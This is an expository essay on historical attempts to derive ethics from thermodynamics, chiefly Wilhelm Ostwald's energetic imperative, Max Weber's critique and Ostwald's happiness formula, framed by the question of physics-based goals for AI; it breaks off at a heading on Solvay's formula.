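# Deriving values from thermodynamics: past attempts and what they show about physics-based goals for AI

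## Energy, entropy and the step from facts to values

Thermodynamics is the physics of heat, work and the conversion of one into the other. It began with the question of how much work a steam engine can get out of its fuel. Since about 1900, some scientists and reformers have also tried to derive ethics or social policy from it. The German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald made the careful use of energy a moral rule. The Belgian industrialist Ernest Solvay, the American movement Technocracy Inc. and the ecologist Howard Odum each proposed to judge or run societies by their energy flows. In the 2020s, the founders of effective accelerationism, a movement in favour of faster technological growth, also appealed to thermodynamics.

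People who design AI systems have a reason to find the idea attractive. They need to state the goal a system will pursue, and human values are hard to write down and differ from person to person. A physics-based objective seems to avoid this difficulty because it is defined in physical or information-theoretic quantities, without naming human preferences. Instruments can measure energy in joules, for example, and the size of a joule does not depend on place or opinion. The physicist Max Tegmark is among those who have asked whether such a goal could work.

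### The two laws, free energy and efficiency

The first law of thermodynamics is the conservation of energy. Energy can change form, as when a fuel's chemical energy becomes heat or motion, but the total amount stays constant. The second law concerns entropy, a measure of how spread out energy is. According to a lecture at Thomas Aquinas College (2023), the German physicist Rudolf Clausius coined the word in 1865 and put both laws into one sentence: "The energy of the universe is constant, the entropy strives toward a maximum." Under the second law, as lecture notes from Harvard state it, the total entropy of a system and its surroundings never decreases. Entropy can still fall in one place. A refrigerator lowers the entropy of the food inside it and raises the entropy of the kitchen by at least as much.

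Thermodynamic free energy is the part of a system's energy that can be turned into work. For a system at constant temperature T, with internal energy U and entropy S, it is F = U − TS. In an isolated system, which exchanges nothing with its surroundings, every real process uses up some free energy. When people speak of "using energy", they usually mean using free energy, since energy itself is conserved under the first law.

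A worked number makes the difference plain. Take 1 kilowatt-hour (kWh) of heat from a large source at 60 °C, in surroundings at 20 °C. On the absolute scale these temperatures are 333 and 293 kelvin. Clausius's entropy is heat divided by absolute temperature, so the source loses 1/333 of a unit of entropy (in kWh per kelvin) when the heat leaves it. By the second law the surroundings have to gain at least that much, which means that at least 293/333 of the heat, or 0.88 kWh, must end up in them. Only the remainder can become work:

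1 − 293/333 ≈ 0.12 kWh.

No improvement in engineering can raise this 0.12 kWh limit. A kilowatt-hour of electricity can do nearly a full kilowatt-hour of work, while a kilowatt-hour of heat at 20 °C can do none in a room at the same temperature. If the source is a tank of water that cools to room temperature as it gives up its heat, the limit drops by about half, to roughly 0.06 kWh. If the heat leaks from the large source into the room without doing any work, total entropy rises by about 1,476 joules per kelvin, and the opportunity to get 0.12 kWh of work from it is permanently lost.

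Efficiency is useful energy obtained divided by energy put in. *Efficient use of energy*, a 1975 summary in Physics Today of a study for the American Physical Society, puts "desired energy transfer" in the numerator. The word "desired" matters because a lamp also heats the room it lights, and whether that heat counts as output depends on why someone switched the lamp on.

The physicists in that study called this ratio first-law efficiency and preferred second-law efficiency, which compares the heat or work a device delivers with the most that any device could deliver for the same task from the same input. Their example is a furnace that supplies air at 43 °C to a house when it is freezing outside. Its first-law efficiency is 0.60, because 60% of the fuel's energy reaches the rooms. But the same amount of energy, in the form of work, could drive an ideal heat pump, which would move heat from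 the cold air outside into the house and deliver about 7.3 units of heat for each unit of work. Dividing 0.60 by 7.3 gives a second-law efficiency of 0.082. IEER's *The Second Law of Thermodynamics* gives a typical gas furnace a higher first-law efficiency, 85 or 90%, but a second-law efficiency of still only a few percent.

### Entropy and the choice of description

Clausius defined entropy without mentioning atoms. The statistical definition, which goes back to the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, is S = k log W. Here k is a constant and W is the number of microscopic arrangements (the position and velocity of every atom) that fit a given large-scale description, such as a volume, pressure and temperature. Entropy is therefore a property of the description, or of the whole set of arrangements that fit it, rather than of any single arrangement.

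For *Entropy as Disorder*, Styer (2019) had a computer scatter 169 squares at random over 1,225 sites, then make a second picture with the added rule that no two squares could sit on adjacent sites. The second picture looks smoother, and most of the hundreds of people he asked, physicists included, thought it came from the pool of arrangements with the higher entropy. It came from the pool with the lower entropy, because the extra rule allows fewer arrangements. The second picture also belongs to both pools, so one can't state its entropy without specifying the rule.

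In *The Gibbs Paradox*, the American physicist E. T. Jaynes (1992) argued that two experimenters can correctly assign different entropies to the same microscopic state of real matter, because they have different sets of measurements in mind. In his thought experiment, argon comes in two kinds that no present-day experiment can tell apart, and a partition happens to separate equal amounts of them. Someone removes the partition and the gases mix. A physicist today would see nothing happen and record an entropy change of zero, and every measurement she could make would be consistent with that result.

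Now suppose a later physicist discovers a metal, which Jaynes called Whifnium, that lets one kind of argon through and stops the other. For this physicist, the same mixing raises the entropy by nR log 2, where n is the number of moles of gas and R is the gas constant. If a sliding piston of Whifnium replaces the partition, one kind of argon passes through while the other pushes the piston along and does work. A second piston, made of a metal with the opposite property, collects the rest of the work. Together they yield about 1,700 joules for one mole at 20 °C, which equals the absolute temperature times the entropy of mixing. The earlier physicist, watching this, would think she saw heat turn entirely into work, in breach of the second law.

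Jaynes did not accept that this makes entropy subjective in any damaging sense. He pointed out that the number of fish a person catches is an objective fact, even though it depends on what the person knows about fish. Once an experimenter has settled which large-scale variables to measure and control, the entropy is a definite function of them, and the second law holds for anything the experimenter can reliably do with them. McGlynn (2025), writing for students and teachers of physics, endorses this treatment as logically consistent. Working physicists routinely choose which variables to use. *Thermodynamic Speed Limits in Isolated Quantum Systems* (2026) uses three different "coarse-grainings", or ways of lumping microscopic states together, and matches them to different physical processes. One follows how energy is spread through space, for example, and another follows the energy levels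 of the whole system.

This freedom has limits. *Are Entropy Bounds Epistemic?* (2023) reports an argument that the number of independent ways in which a system can vary caps its entropy under every coarse-graining, so a bound that held for all observers would probably reflect something in the system itself. An ordinary gas also has so many particles that reasonable ways of dividing up its states give almost the same entropy. The choice of description therefore matters little for a boiler, but it matters more for anyone who proposes to raise or lower the entropy of a society, because there is no agreed list of large-scale variables for describing one.

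### From "is" to "ought"

Statements of fact alone do not establish what should be done. Philosophers call this the is-ought gap, and the idea is older than thermodynamics. The Scottish philosopher David Hume noticed that writers on morals would describe what is the case for some time, then suddenly switch to what ought to be without explaining how they got there. "This change is imperceptible; but is, however, of the last consequence," he wrote in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* (1740), a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*.

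One of Hume's examples is relevant here because it involves only physical processes. An oak drops a seed, which grows into a sapling that eventually overtops the parent tree and kills it. The sapling has the same relations to the oak as a child who murders a parent has to that parent, since in both cases the offspring destroys what produced it. Nobody thinks the sapling is guilty, so Hume concluded that the child's guilt cannot consist in those relations.

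Scholars disagree about how much Hume meant by the passage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant twentieth-century reading is that no set of purely factual premises can validly lead to a moral conclusion, which the British philosopher R. M. Hare called "Hume's Law". Others think Hume was describing how people first come to tell virtue from vice, which requires feelings of approval and disapproval as well as reasoning. A table of energy flows is not enough on either reading, because it contains neither a moral premise nor feelings of approval or disapproval. G. E. Moore, Arthur Prior and the ethical naturalists, who hold that moral facts are a kind of natural fact, disagreed about whether every step from fact to value fails.

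In arguments from thermodynamics the gap can be very short:

- This process wastes energy.
- So it is wrong.

The second line follows from the first only if someone adds that wasting energy is wrong. This is a bridge premise, an extra premise, often unstated, that takes an argument from a physical fact to a value. Adding it makes the argument valid, and anyone who wants to resist the conclusion now knows what to dispute. This premise is open to dispute, because a driver who brakes hard to avoid a child does the right thing, even though braking turns the car's motion into heat that nobody can use.

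The verb "wastes" makes the gap between facts and values easier to miss. No energy disappears in a wasteful process, so calling it wasteful means that energy went somewhere other than where somebody wanted it. If the premise were purely physical, such as "this process raises total entropy by 1,476 joules per kelvin", hardly anyone would be tempted to conclude directly that the process is wrong.

### Six places where a value choice can enter

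A hidden value choice is a value judgement inside a measure that looks neutral. It can enter a physical measure in six places: the quantity, the system boundary, the direction, the weights, the time horizon and the bridge premise.

The choice of which quantity to measure affects what a furnace owner buys. The furnace that scores 0.60 for energy scores 0.082 for the capacity to do work. An owner who uses the energy score will look for a furnace that loses less heat up the flue. If the owner uses the score for capacity to do work instead, they will see that even a perfect furnace does badly and will consider a heat pump.

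The system boundary determines which people, things and flows a calculation counts. Marc Ross (1980), in *Efficient use of energy revisited*, used the car as an example. The engine and drive train turn about 12% of the fuel's energy into rotation of the wheels. If the calculation also includes the car's weight, air drag and rolling resistance, all of which a designer could reduce, the figure falls below 3%. If it includes the purpose of the trip, which is to get people to work, shops and friends, then the layout of the city also counts. Ross thought the efficiency of a typical American metropolitan area was very low, though nobody had calculated it. In the limit, the efficiency is zero, because changing only a body's location leaves its thermodynamic state the same. Each boundary gives a correct number, but the choice of boundary affects whether better engines or different towns seem to be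 the improvement needed.

Direction is whether more of the quantity is good or bad. Two people can agree on every measurement of the world's free energy and still disagree about whether humanity should save it for later generations or use it as fast as possible. The second law does not settle their disagreement, because total entropy rises either way. The word "entropy" does not settle it either, because, as Styer points out, its physical sense does not mean undesirability or wickedness.

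Any measure that adds unlike things together needs weights. Imagine two power plants that each burn 100 units of fuel and sell their spare heat at 60 °C. The first delivers 30 units of electricity and 50 of heat, and the second delivers 38 of electricity and 30 of heat. If a unit of heat counts as much as a unit of electricity, the first plant scores higher, by 80 to 68. If heat counts only for the work it could do, at 0.12 per unit, the second scores higher, by about 42 to 36. Physics determines the 0.12 but not the decision to count heat by the work it could do, and a family that wants a warm house may see no reason to count it that way. Adding up benefits to different people raises the same difficulty in a harder form.

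The time horizon is the period over which gains and losses count. Suppose insulation for a house takes 1,000 kWh to manufacture and saves 500 kWh each winter. Over one winter it is a net loss of 500 kWh, and over ten it is a net gain of 4,000 kWh. Time also affects the standard of comparison. An engine reaches the thermodynamic limit on efficiency only if it runs infinitely slowly. The US National Academies describe an alternative measure that compares a process with the best possible one under a time or rate constraint, which somebody has to choose.

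A measure with a quantity, a boundary, a direction, weights and a horizon can rank actions, but the bridge premise, that people ought to follow the ranking, has to come from somewhere else. Many writers leave this premise unstated. Ostwald stated his as a slogan, which Kim (2006), in *Wilhelm Ostwald (1853-1932)*, translates as "waste no energy, utilize it!"

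## Efficiency as the measure of good: Ostwald's energetic imperative

Wilhelm Ostwald (1853–1932) helped found physical chemistry and won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1909. From the 1890s he also argued for "energetics", the doctrine that energy is the only physical reality and that matter is a complex of energies. He wanted a physics without atoms. Ludwig Boltzmann and Max Planck opposed him, and Kim dates the end of energetics as a scientific programme to a meeting of German scientists in 1895. Ostwald then applied the idea to philosophy and society. He gave up his chair at Leipzig in 1906, retired to a country house he named "Landhaus Energie", and in 1909 published *Energetische Grundlagen der Kulturwissenschaft* ("Energetic Foundations of a Science of Culture").

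His mistake about atoms does not refute his ethics. The ethics needs only the two laws of thermodynamics, which hold with or without atoms.

### From free energy to a rule of conduct

When people convert energy from one form to another, some of it always ends up in forms they did not want. Ostwald called the initial energy the raw energy, A, and the energy they wanted the useful energy, B. He named the ratio B/A, which is the efficiency of the conversion, the *Güteverhältnis*, literally the "goodness proportion". Matthias Neuber's *Ostwald, Weber und die ‚energetischen Grundlagen' der Kulturwissenschaft* quotes the original definition, in which B is the particular energy "we" are striving for, so somebody's purpose is part of the ratio's definition.

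Ostwald's favourite example was lighting. By his figures, a petroleum lamp turned 3% of its fuel's chemical energy into light and a modern gas lamp about 10%. The Deutsches Museum in Munich displayed a row of gas lamps that all burned the same amount of gas. The oldest were too dim for a hallway and the newest too bright to look at directly. Ostwald thought the row made cultural progress visible.

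Ostwald cared about the conversion ratio because, under the second law, sunlight and falling water lose their free energy whether or not anyone uses it. He defined culture as the way, and the extent to which, people turn nature's raw energies to their own purposes. Culture in this sense has two tasks, to obtain more raw energy and to convert it at a better ratio. He considered the better ratio more important because a growing population makes ever greater demands on the supply.

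Ostwald also recognized that people give up some free energy to get results sooner, because nobody can wait for an infinitely slow conversion. He held that there is always a best compromise, beyond which going faster is not worth the extra loss. Where it lies depends on how much people value their time, which the second law does not determine.

In outline, his argument runs as follows:

1. Every event converts energy, and every real conversion uses up free energy.
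2. Nobody can recover free energy once it has gone.
3. Whatever people want to do requires free energy.
4. Culture is the work of directing free energy to human purposes before it dissipates.
5. So waste no energy, but use it.

The first three steps are physics, or close to it. The fourth is a definition, which doesn't give anyone a reason to want more of the thing defined. To reach the fifth, Ostwald needed a bridge premise, such as that people ought to advance culture in this sense, or that the purposes they spend energy on are worth pursuing. The word "use" makes this premise easy to overlook because it can suggest a worthwhile purpose, even though it applies to energy that drives a thumbscrew as well as energy that drives a printing press.

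Ostwald came closest to filling the gap in an autobiographical essay of 1923, which Neuber quotes. He argued that if every process could run backwards without using up free energy, people could undo any state they disliked and would have no need to prefer one thing to another. But undoing things does use it up, and the accessible supply is limited, so all life is a competition for it. This explains well why choices matter, since someone with limited free energy has to give up one thing to get another, but it gives no basis for deciding whether a hospital or a casino should get the fuel.

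By Ostwald's own later account, the idea began almost as a game. Because no one can ever undo the loss when energy dissipates, he compared dissipation to the sin against the Holy Ghost, the only sin that Christian teaching calls unforgivable. He took ten to fifteen years to develop this into the finished rule, which he named the "energetic imperative" in discussions between about 1908 and 1910. The comparison moves from "irreversible" to "unforgivable", but some irreversible acts, such as boiling an egg, are not wrong at all.

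Ostwald meant the rule to cover everything, and he called the efficiency ratio the general measure of human affairs. Every occupation, he wrote, exists to bring about some desired transformation of energy. By this measure, a prince who keeps the machinery of state running with little friction and a bicycle that takes its owner to work are both good because they avoid unnecessary waste.

### Kant's imperative as a special case

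Ostwald chose the name "energetic imperative" as a deliberate challenge to Immanuel Kant. Kant's categorical imperative requires people to act only on principles they could will to be a general law. Kant presented it as a demand of pure reason that does not depend on facts about nature. Ostwald replied that "general law" means a law regulating how people deal with one another, so the supposedly formal principle has social content.

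Ostwald then asked how the second law limits a society's prosperity. He reasoned that every unfair act provokes opposition and that opposition dissipates energy, so a society must treat its members fairly to avoid wasting energy. This made Kant's rule a special case of the energetic imperative. Ostwald eventually decided that his imperative was superior to Kant's because it governs everything a person does, including what they do alone.

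The derivation assumes that unfairness always provokes opposition, which is a claim about human behavior with many exceptions. A swindler whose victims never find out meets no resistance, and neither does a generation that leaves its debts to people not yet born. If unfairness is wrong because it dissipates energy, these acts are wrong only to the extent that they waste energy in some other way. Under Kant's principle, a swindle is equally wrong whether or not anyone detects it, so the principle can't be a special case of the energetic imperative.

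A further difficulty arises even where opposition does occur. If workers strike against an unfair wage, machines sit idle and goods spoil, and the factory can end the loss by paying more or by calling in the police. Ostwald assumed that fairness would waste less energy, but his rule favours repression wherever repression wastes less.

### Peace, language, science and law

Ostwald used the imperative to decide which causes to support. When the German Language Society asked for his help, he declined because he could not see how its work would reduce waste. He helped the peace movement because he regarded war as an enormous waste. Fighting uses up raw energy that a legal settlement would leave free for other things, and he thought this was as true of states as of individuals. In a 1909 newspaper essay he argued that frontiers had worked while people moved on the ground, but that nobody could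 build a fence high enough to stop an aeroplane. Political and economic borders, which he also considered a huge waste, would therefore have to go. He spoke on "Culture and War" at the Stockholm peace congress of 1910. In a French magazine he urged France to disarm on its own, assuring readers that Germany wanted war with nobody, a political forecast that proved wrong.

Ostwald wanted an artificial world language for similar reasons. Kim explains that he expected it to save the energy that irregular natural languages require, train students to think more logically, and remove a barrier to scientific and technical education. He attacked duplicated effort in science. In 1911 he founded two organisations to put the imperative into practice. The Association of Chemical Societies was meant to stop national societies from repeating each other's work, and *Die Brücke* ("The Bridge") was meant to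 serve as a "Brain of Mankind" by organising the organisers. He also wanted schools to drop Latin and Greek, and he dismissed philology, the study of languages and texts, as a "paper science" because it predicted nothing.

Ostwald became interested in law through a case about stolen electricity. A man had secretly tapped someone else's supply to run a lamp, and the court would not call it theft because German law defined theft as taking a movable *thing*. No electric charge had gone missing from the circuit either. Ostwald pointed out that the man had taken energy, which a power station makes from coal and sells. Parliament then passed a new law to cover such cases. Physics was useful here for identifying what the owner had lost, but people already accepted the premise that nobody should take what others have paid for.

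Ostwald's proposals on punishment were bolder. He wanted sentences to preserve an offender's capacity to work for society, and he recommended castration for people he believed had an instinct for murder. He also thought socially prominent people should get milder prison terms because prison is harder on them, a proposal with little apparent basis in energy accounting.

In each proposal, Ostwald classified something as waste and then used the imperative to argue against it. A philologist would not have classified the hours spent on Greek as waste, and a nationalist would not have classified border guards that way. They would have disagreed with Ostwald about what counts as useful output, which has to be settled before anyone can calculate efficiency.

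### The Monist League: euthanasia and the war

In 1911 Ostwald became president of the German Monist League, which the zoologist Ernst Haeckel had founded to promote a scientific world view in place of Christianity. He preached "Monist Sunday Sermons" and campaigned for people to leave the churches. He started a journal for the league, *Das Monistische Jahrhundert* ("The Monist Century").

In 1913, during Ostwald's presidency, the league debated euthanasia. *Fortschritt als Ideologie*, a study of Ostwald and monism, calls this the Gerkan debate. The league's journal printed a euthanasia bill, and Le Quotidien du Médecin's *L'euthanasie ou le droit à la mort douce* reproduces the bill's opening articles. These would give anyone with an incurable illness a right to euthanasia. A court would establish the right at the patient's request, after an examination by a forensic doctor and two specialists.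 The bill is evidence of what the league discussed under Ostwald, not of his own position.

The right in these articles starts with the patient's own request, which has no place in an energy calculation, and nothing else in the articles depends on energy. Someone who applied the imperative strictly might conclude that the patient's consent is irrelevant, because an incurable patient consumes food, heat and nursing and returns no work. Someone else could argue from the same imperative that a state which kills its sick will frighten everybody else, and that fear breeds opposition, which wastes energy. Both would be reasoning as Ostwald did about fairness.

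The distinction between these grounds became important in Germany. According to T4-Denkmal's *The debate about the »annihilation of life unworthy of life«*, the philosophy student Adolf Jost had called for a "right to die" in 1895 on the grounds of compassion for the seriously ill and the lack of benefit in their lives. After the First World War, the jurist Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche made the debate much more radical. A calculation of benefit can leave out the patient's interests, which are the concern of compassion, and a rule against waste does not specify which of the two to use.

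The war tested the imperative in a similar way. *Fortschritt als Ideologie* follows a section headed "Through organisation to peace" with one headed "August 1914: Through organisation to victory". Ostwald's plans for language changed in the same direction. Before the war he had promoted an international artificial language, but in 1916 he proposed *Weltdeutsch* ("World German"), a simplified German for international use, which reflected the nationalism of the war years. The two schemes are equally good when measured by energy, since any single language would save the energy spent on translation. The choice of language matters a great deal to a Frenchman or a Pole, but the efficiency ratio does not measure this.

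An energetic case is easy to make for either side of the war question. A pacifist counts the shells, the ruined towns and the dead. A supporter of the war counts the energy saved over a century if a victorious, well-organised Germany abolished customs posts, rival armies and duplicated administrations. They disagree about the time horizon, what victory would bring, and whether a Belgian's freedom counts as useful output. Nobody did the calculation, and doing it would not have settled the dispute over Belgian freedom. Monism in general was just as flexible. *The Riddles of Monism* describes monists who thought that races with more advanced cultures drove history forward, and whose monism served as an ideology of imperialism.

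Kim writes that the First World War crippled Ostwald's liberal and pacifist vision, and that Nazi propaganda later distorted the "monistic imperative of unity and efficiency" to destructive ends. "Distorted" is fair to the views Ostwald expressed in Stockholm, but it is harder to say what the propagandists would have had to change in the imperative itself.

### Weber's review

The sociologist Max Weber reviewed Ostwald's book the year it came out, in *"Energetic" Theories of Culture* (1909, translated 1984), which is long, learned and very rude. In letters from 1909 that Neuber quotes, Weber said that Ostwald's energetic sociology filled him with horror, and he declined to chair the new German Sociological Society because he meant to attack people like Ostwald without restraint. He still thought the book worth analyzing in detail, as a typical example of what he called naturalism, "the attempt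 to derive value judgment from scientific facts".

According to Weber, Ostwald considered replacing fights with a legal order "totally analogous" to replacing a petroleum lamp of 2% efficiency with a gas lamp of 10%. (Weber's 2% is slightly below the figure in Ostwald's book.) Everyone agrees that a lamp is there to give light, and light and gas can both be measured in joules. But a legal order has no agreed output and no way to measure one. Two legal systems may keep the peace with equally little energy while one of them protects slavery.

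The word *Güteverhältnis* made the jump from efficiency to goodness harder to notice. Mikkelsen (1984), in *Translator's Note to "Energetic" Theories of Culture*, observes that the related word *Gütegrad* is a purely technical term for efficiency, while *Güte* alone can mean goodness, generosity or even grace. He accuses Ostwald of turning description into praise by sleight of hand, and chose the awkward English "goodness proportion" to preserve the ambiguity. Ostwald could have answered, correctly, that he was following engineers' usage. The problem arises only when someone applies the term outside engineering and treats a high score as a reason to approve of a law or a state.

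Weber next criticized the idea that a more advanced culture is one that manages energy better. He thought this was often factually wrong, since advanced cultures do not, for example, use less human energy in absolute terms. Defining "advanced" as "managing energy better" makes the claim true, but only as a tautology. Ostwald needed the claim to be both informative and necessarily true, and neither reading makes it both.

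The history of technology did not fit Ostwald's efficiency measure either. Weber pointed out that human muscle converts the energy in food into work more efficiently than the engines that were replacing it. If cultural progress were simply progress in efficiency, the move from muscle to steam would have been a step backwards. Muscle turns roughly a quarter of the energy it uses into work, more than most steam engines did in 1909. Weber went too far when he added that no machine could ever match muscle, since large modern engines and turbines do better. But his argument depends only on the fact that less efficient machines once replaced muscle.

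They did so because of cost, and economic cost does not follow energy use. Weber wrote that nobody could explain the change from the hand loom to the power loom by adding up the coal, food and other energy used to make a yard of cloth on each. He added that if someone invented a device that turned sunlight directly into electricity, its efficiency ratio might be many times worse than that of a coal-fired steam engine, and it might still far outsell the engine. Something close to this has now happened. A commercial solar panel converts around a fifth of the sunlight that reaches it, and a coal plant converts a third or more of the energy in its coal, yet new solar farms often sell cheaper electricity.

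Ostwald had a partial reply to both examples, because he had given culture two tasks, to open up new raw energy and to convert it efficiently. Steam engines and solar panels do the first even where they do the second badly. Weber complained that Ostwald named both tasks and then wrote as if only efficiency mattered. But with two goals, somebody has to decide how much efficiency to give up for how much extra supply, so the "general measure of human affairs" is no longer a single number.

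Weber also found things that the measure left out. Industry scatters iron, copper and zinc as irretrievably as it dissipates free energy, and he estimated that it could exhaust these metals in little more than a thousand years if the rate of use kept rising. Sunlight will last far longer, so a measure that counts only energy overlooks the scarcer resource. The measure suits art even less well. A perfectly made table contains no more usable heat than a lump of wood of the same size, though making it consumed a great deal of irrecoverable energy. By the goodness proportion, the best painter would be the one nicknamed "Luca fa presto", or "Luca works fast". The measure also fails to distinguish correct judgements from mistaken ones, since both may take the brain the same effort.

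Weber's criticism is sharpest in his satire on punishment. If energy is the standard, he proposed, the state should add up the energy that goes into prison walls, arrests and the guards' metabolism, and then find the way of removing troublemakers that uses the least. Flogging and hanging would both use less energy than the castration that Ostwald recommended. Because Ostwald wanted to preserve useful labour, the penalty should also depend on the criminal's profession. Pensioners, philologists and historians contribute nothing to the goodness proportion, so the state should hang them, perhaps before they commit any crime. It would only flog workers, technicians, entrepreneurs and chemists, whom the satire ranks as the most valuable people of all.

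This is a serious argument in comic form. Ostwald would obviously have refused to hang the historians. Weber wrote that if he refused, he had to admit he was deciding on grounds other than energy, although he had promised to offer only energetic ones. Weber thought Ostwald's proposals on equality before the law came from the old tradition of natural law and were merely restated in the vocabulary of energetics. A defender could reply that hanging innocent people would spread terror and so waste energy, but then the wrongness of killing a historian would depend on how other people reacted.

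Ostwald had also written that the general problem of living things is to secure the longest possible life, with the species counted as a collective whole. Weber asked what justified bringing in the species. "So what do I care about 'the species'?" he wrote. A person who would rather live well than help humanity to last has made no mistake in physics. Weber argued that no ratio of useful to raw energy could establish a duty to the species. In the terms of the previous section, Ostwald had drawn a system boundary around all of humanity, present and future, without giving a reason.

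Finally, Weber worried that anyone who preaches order and regards passion for non-technical ideals as a waste of energy will end up teaching people to submit to whatever powers exist, even if, like Ostwald, they don't want to. Freedom of conviction has no particular technical value, so a consistent energeticist has no grounds for protecting it when it gets in the way. The strike example supports Weber's argument.

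Ostwald never answered the review. Looking back in 1923, he blamed the bitter opposition of German specialists on their ignorance of the laws of energy. But Weber did not dispute those laws in his main objections. He remarked that economic theory would be just as valid if physicists gave up the conservation of energy.

### What Weber conceded, and the case for Ostwald

Weber thought it entirely proper to draw up the physical and chemical balance sheets of technical and economic developments. He declared his "unreserved agreement" with Ostwald's call for someone to work out everything that follows from applying the laws of energy to society. He added that economists' theories of production would be less ambiguous if they paid attention to how physicists and chemists form their concepts. But he rejected the claim that energetics could be the *foundation* of social science, and the habit of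 slipping practical demands into the accounts. He even said it would be a pleasure to work with Ostwald on the problem of technology and culture.

Neuber goes further and argues that Ostwald committed no fallacy, because he did not derive an "ought" from an "is". On his reading, Ostwald took happiness to be the goal of all culture, which few people would dispute, and offered the imperative as the way to reach it. It would then be what Kant called a hypothetical imperative, which binds only those who share the goal, like "if you want to arrive on time, leave now". Ostwald also tried to show that the formula for happiness and the energetic imperative coincide, so that people live better by wasting less energy.

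This is the most charitable reading, and it repairs the logic, but it requires giving up much of what Ostwald claimed. The value now comes from happiness, and thermodynamics only helps identify the means to it. The energetic imperative becomes hypothetical, so it can't subsume Kant's categorical imperative, which applies to people whatever their goals are. Whether wasting less energy makes people happier is then an empirical question, and people who enjoy wasteful things such as bonfires are evidence against it.

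Stewart (2014), in *Sociology, Culture and Energy*, argues that sociologists have largely ignored Ostwald's contribution to the sociology of energy, mainly because Weber dismissed it. She translated his 1908 essay "Sociological Energetics" to bring it back into discussion. She thinks his strength was his attention to the cultural significance of how people obtain and transform energy. Some of his contemporaries also saw this significance. Georg Simmel compared the exchange of money to the conversion of energy, and Ferdinand Tönnies, opening the first congress of German sociologists in 1910, asked his colleagues to take more account of energy conservation. One can accept all this and still reject the imperative, since a historian can trace how coal changed the family or the state without believing that efficient families are better.

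Ostwald's writing about fuel is the part of his work that most deserves attention today. At the height of the coal age, he warned that the world's coal was a finite, accidental inheritance that humanity would use up in the foreseeable future. A lasting economy would have to live on the energy that arrives from the sun each year. He expected the problem to be far more acute in a hundred years. He looked to water power and photoelectric machines for solutions, and imagined an earth covered with solar devices, with people living comfortably in their shade under smokeless skies. He noted that green plants store only 1 or 2% of the sunlight they receive. He thought a device that captured a few per cent more would relieve working people more than all the charities in the world.

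This forecast has held up very well, and it came directly from Ostwald's habit of asking where energy comes from and how much of it is left. He could conclude from physics that coal would run out and sunlight would keep arriving, but not that his own generation ought to leave some coal for later ones. Burning the entire stock within a century would break no law of thermodynamics, and the people who burned it might live very well. When Ostwald called this "squandering our inheritance", he was already assuming that later generations have a claim to the coal, which is the duty to the species that Weber could not find in the ratio.

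## Formulas with weights: Ostwald's happiness equation and Solvay's social yield

The efficiency ratio depends on a value judgement about what counts as "useful". Longer formulas can include such a judgement in an exponent or coefficient, where it looks like part of the mathematics. Ostwald wrote a formula like this for happiness a few years before he arrived at the energetic imperative, and Ernest Solvay wrote one for how much of a person's energy benefits society.

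### Ostwald's happiness formula

Ostwald looked for a law of happiness during a period of depression. In the chapter of his autobiography that Jack and Scholz (2017) published in English as *The Doctrine of Happiness and Its Applications*, he recalled sensing that great changes in his life were coming. He wanted to study them scientifically because he believed science could explain anything and, if necessary, improve it. After several weeks he had a formula, which he presented in a lecture in Vienna in 1904.

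Szabadváry (1965), in *Wilhelm Ostwald's Happiness Formula*, quotes Ostwald's account of the derivation. In this account, energy flows continuously through every living thing, and the strength of a conscious experience is proportional to the flow. Part of the energy, A, goes into experiences that agree with the person's will, and the rest, W, goes into experiences that the person does not want. Ostwald (1904), in *Theorie des Glücks* ("Theory of Happiness"), meant both as energy in the ordinary physical sense.

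His first idea was that a person is happy when A − W is positive and unhappy when it is negative. He found this result meagre, since people are clever enough to seek what they like and avoid what they dislike without any science. Then he remembered that overcoming difficulties had once made him happy. He concluded that activity must itself be a source of happiness, and the total activity is A + W. Pleasure stops if either A − W or A + W is zero, so he decided to multiply the two terms instead of adding them. With a factor k to convert energy into feeling, the degree of happiness G is

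G = k(A − W)(A + W).

Ostwald used the formula to explain why happiness changes with age. Young people have a large A + W, so they can be intensely happy even when they meet a lot of resistance, and intensely unhappy when W exceeds A. Older people have less energy in total and do better to keep W small. He called happiness despite great resistance "heroic" and happiness with little resistance "quiet". He also claimed that knowing the formula protected him from unhappiness.

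Boltzmann (1905) called Ostwald's formula arbitrary in *Entgegnung auf einen von Prof. Ostwald über das Glück gehaltenen Vortrag* ("Reply to a lecture on happiness given by Prof. Ostwald"). The formula multiplies out to k(A² − W²), and he objected that Ostwald had given no grounds for squaring A and W. Boltzmann also rejected the attempt to reduce happiness to physical energetics.

The objection about the second power is correct, because Ostwald's argument gives no reason to prefer his formula to several others. Neither A nor W can be negative, so A + W is zero only when both are zero, and then A − W is zero as well. The simple difference A − W, which Ostwald had discarded, therefore already meets his condition. So does A − W multiplied by any positive power of A + W, such as its square root or its square.

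The choice affects which life comes out as the happier one. Suppose one person leads a strenuous life with A = 10 and W = 8, and another leads a quiet life with A = 5 and W = 0. With k set to 1, their scores are as follows:

| Formula | Strenuous life (10, 8) | Quiet life (5, 0) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A − W | 2 | 5 | Quiet |
| (A − W) × √(A + W) | 8.5 | 11.2 | Quiet |
| (A − W) × (A + W), Ostwald's formula | 36 | 25 | Strenuous |
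| (A − W) × (A + W)² | 648 | 125 | Strenuous |

The ranking changes when the exponent on A + W passes about 0.7. Each person's energies are the same in every row, so we can't choose between the formulas by measuring energy. Whether someone prefers Ostwald's formula or the simple difference will depend on whether they prefer a strenuous life or a quiet one.

Ostwald could have defended the exponent as a claim about psychology. If people reported their happiness on a reliable scale, a researcher could find the power that best fits their reports, and the exponent would be measured. But Ostwald had only his memory of enjoying difficulties, and his formula doesn't fit that memory well. Because G = k(A² − W²), more unwelcome effort always lowers G if A stays the same. A life with A = 10 and no resistance scores 100, far above the 36 of the strenuous life. The formula fits a climber who enjoys a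 hard ascent only if her effort counts as A, and a calorimeter can't measure whether she made that effort willingly.

The square would matter even more if someone used the formula to share out resources. Suppose 10 units of welcome energy are available and nobody meets any resistance. Giving all of it to one person produces a happiness of 100, while giving 5 units each to two people produces 25 + 25 = 50. Under the simple difference, the total is 10 either way. Ostwald was thinking about how to live his own life, but a planner who took his formula literally would have a reason to concentrate energy in a few people, based entirely on an exponent that nobody had justified. The planner would also have to assume that k is the same for everyone.

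### Solvay's formula for a person

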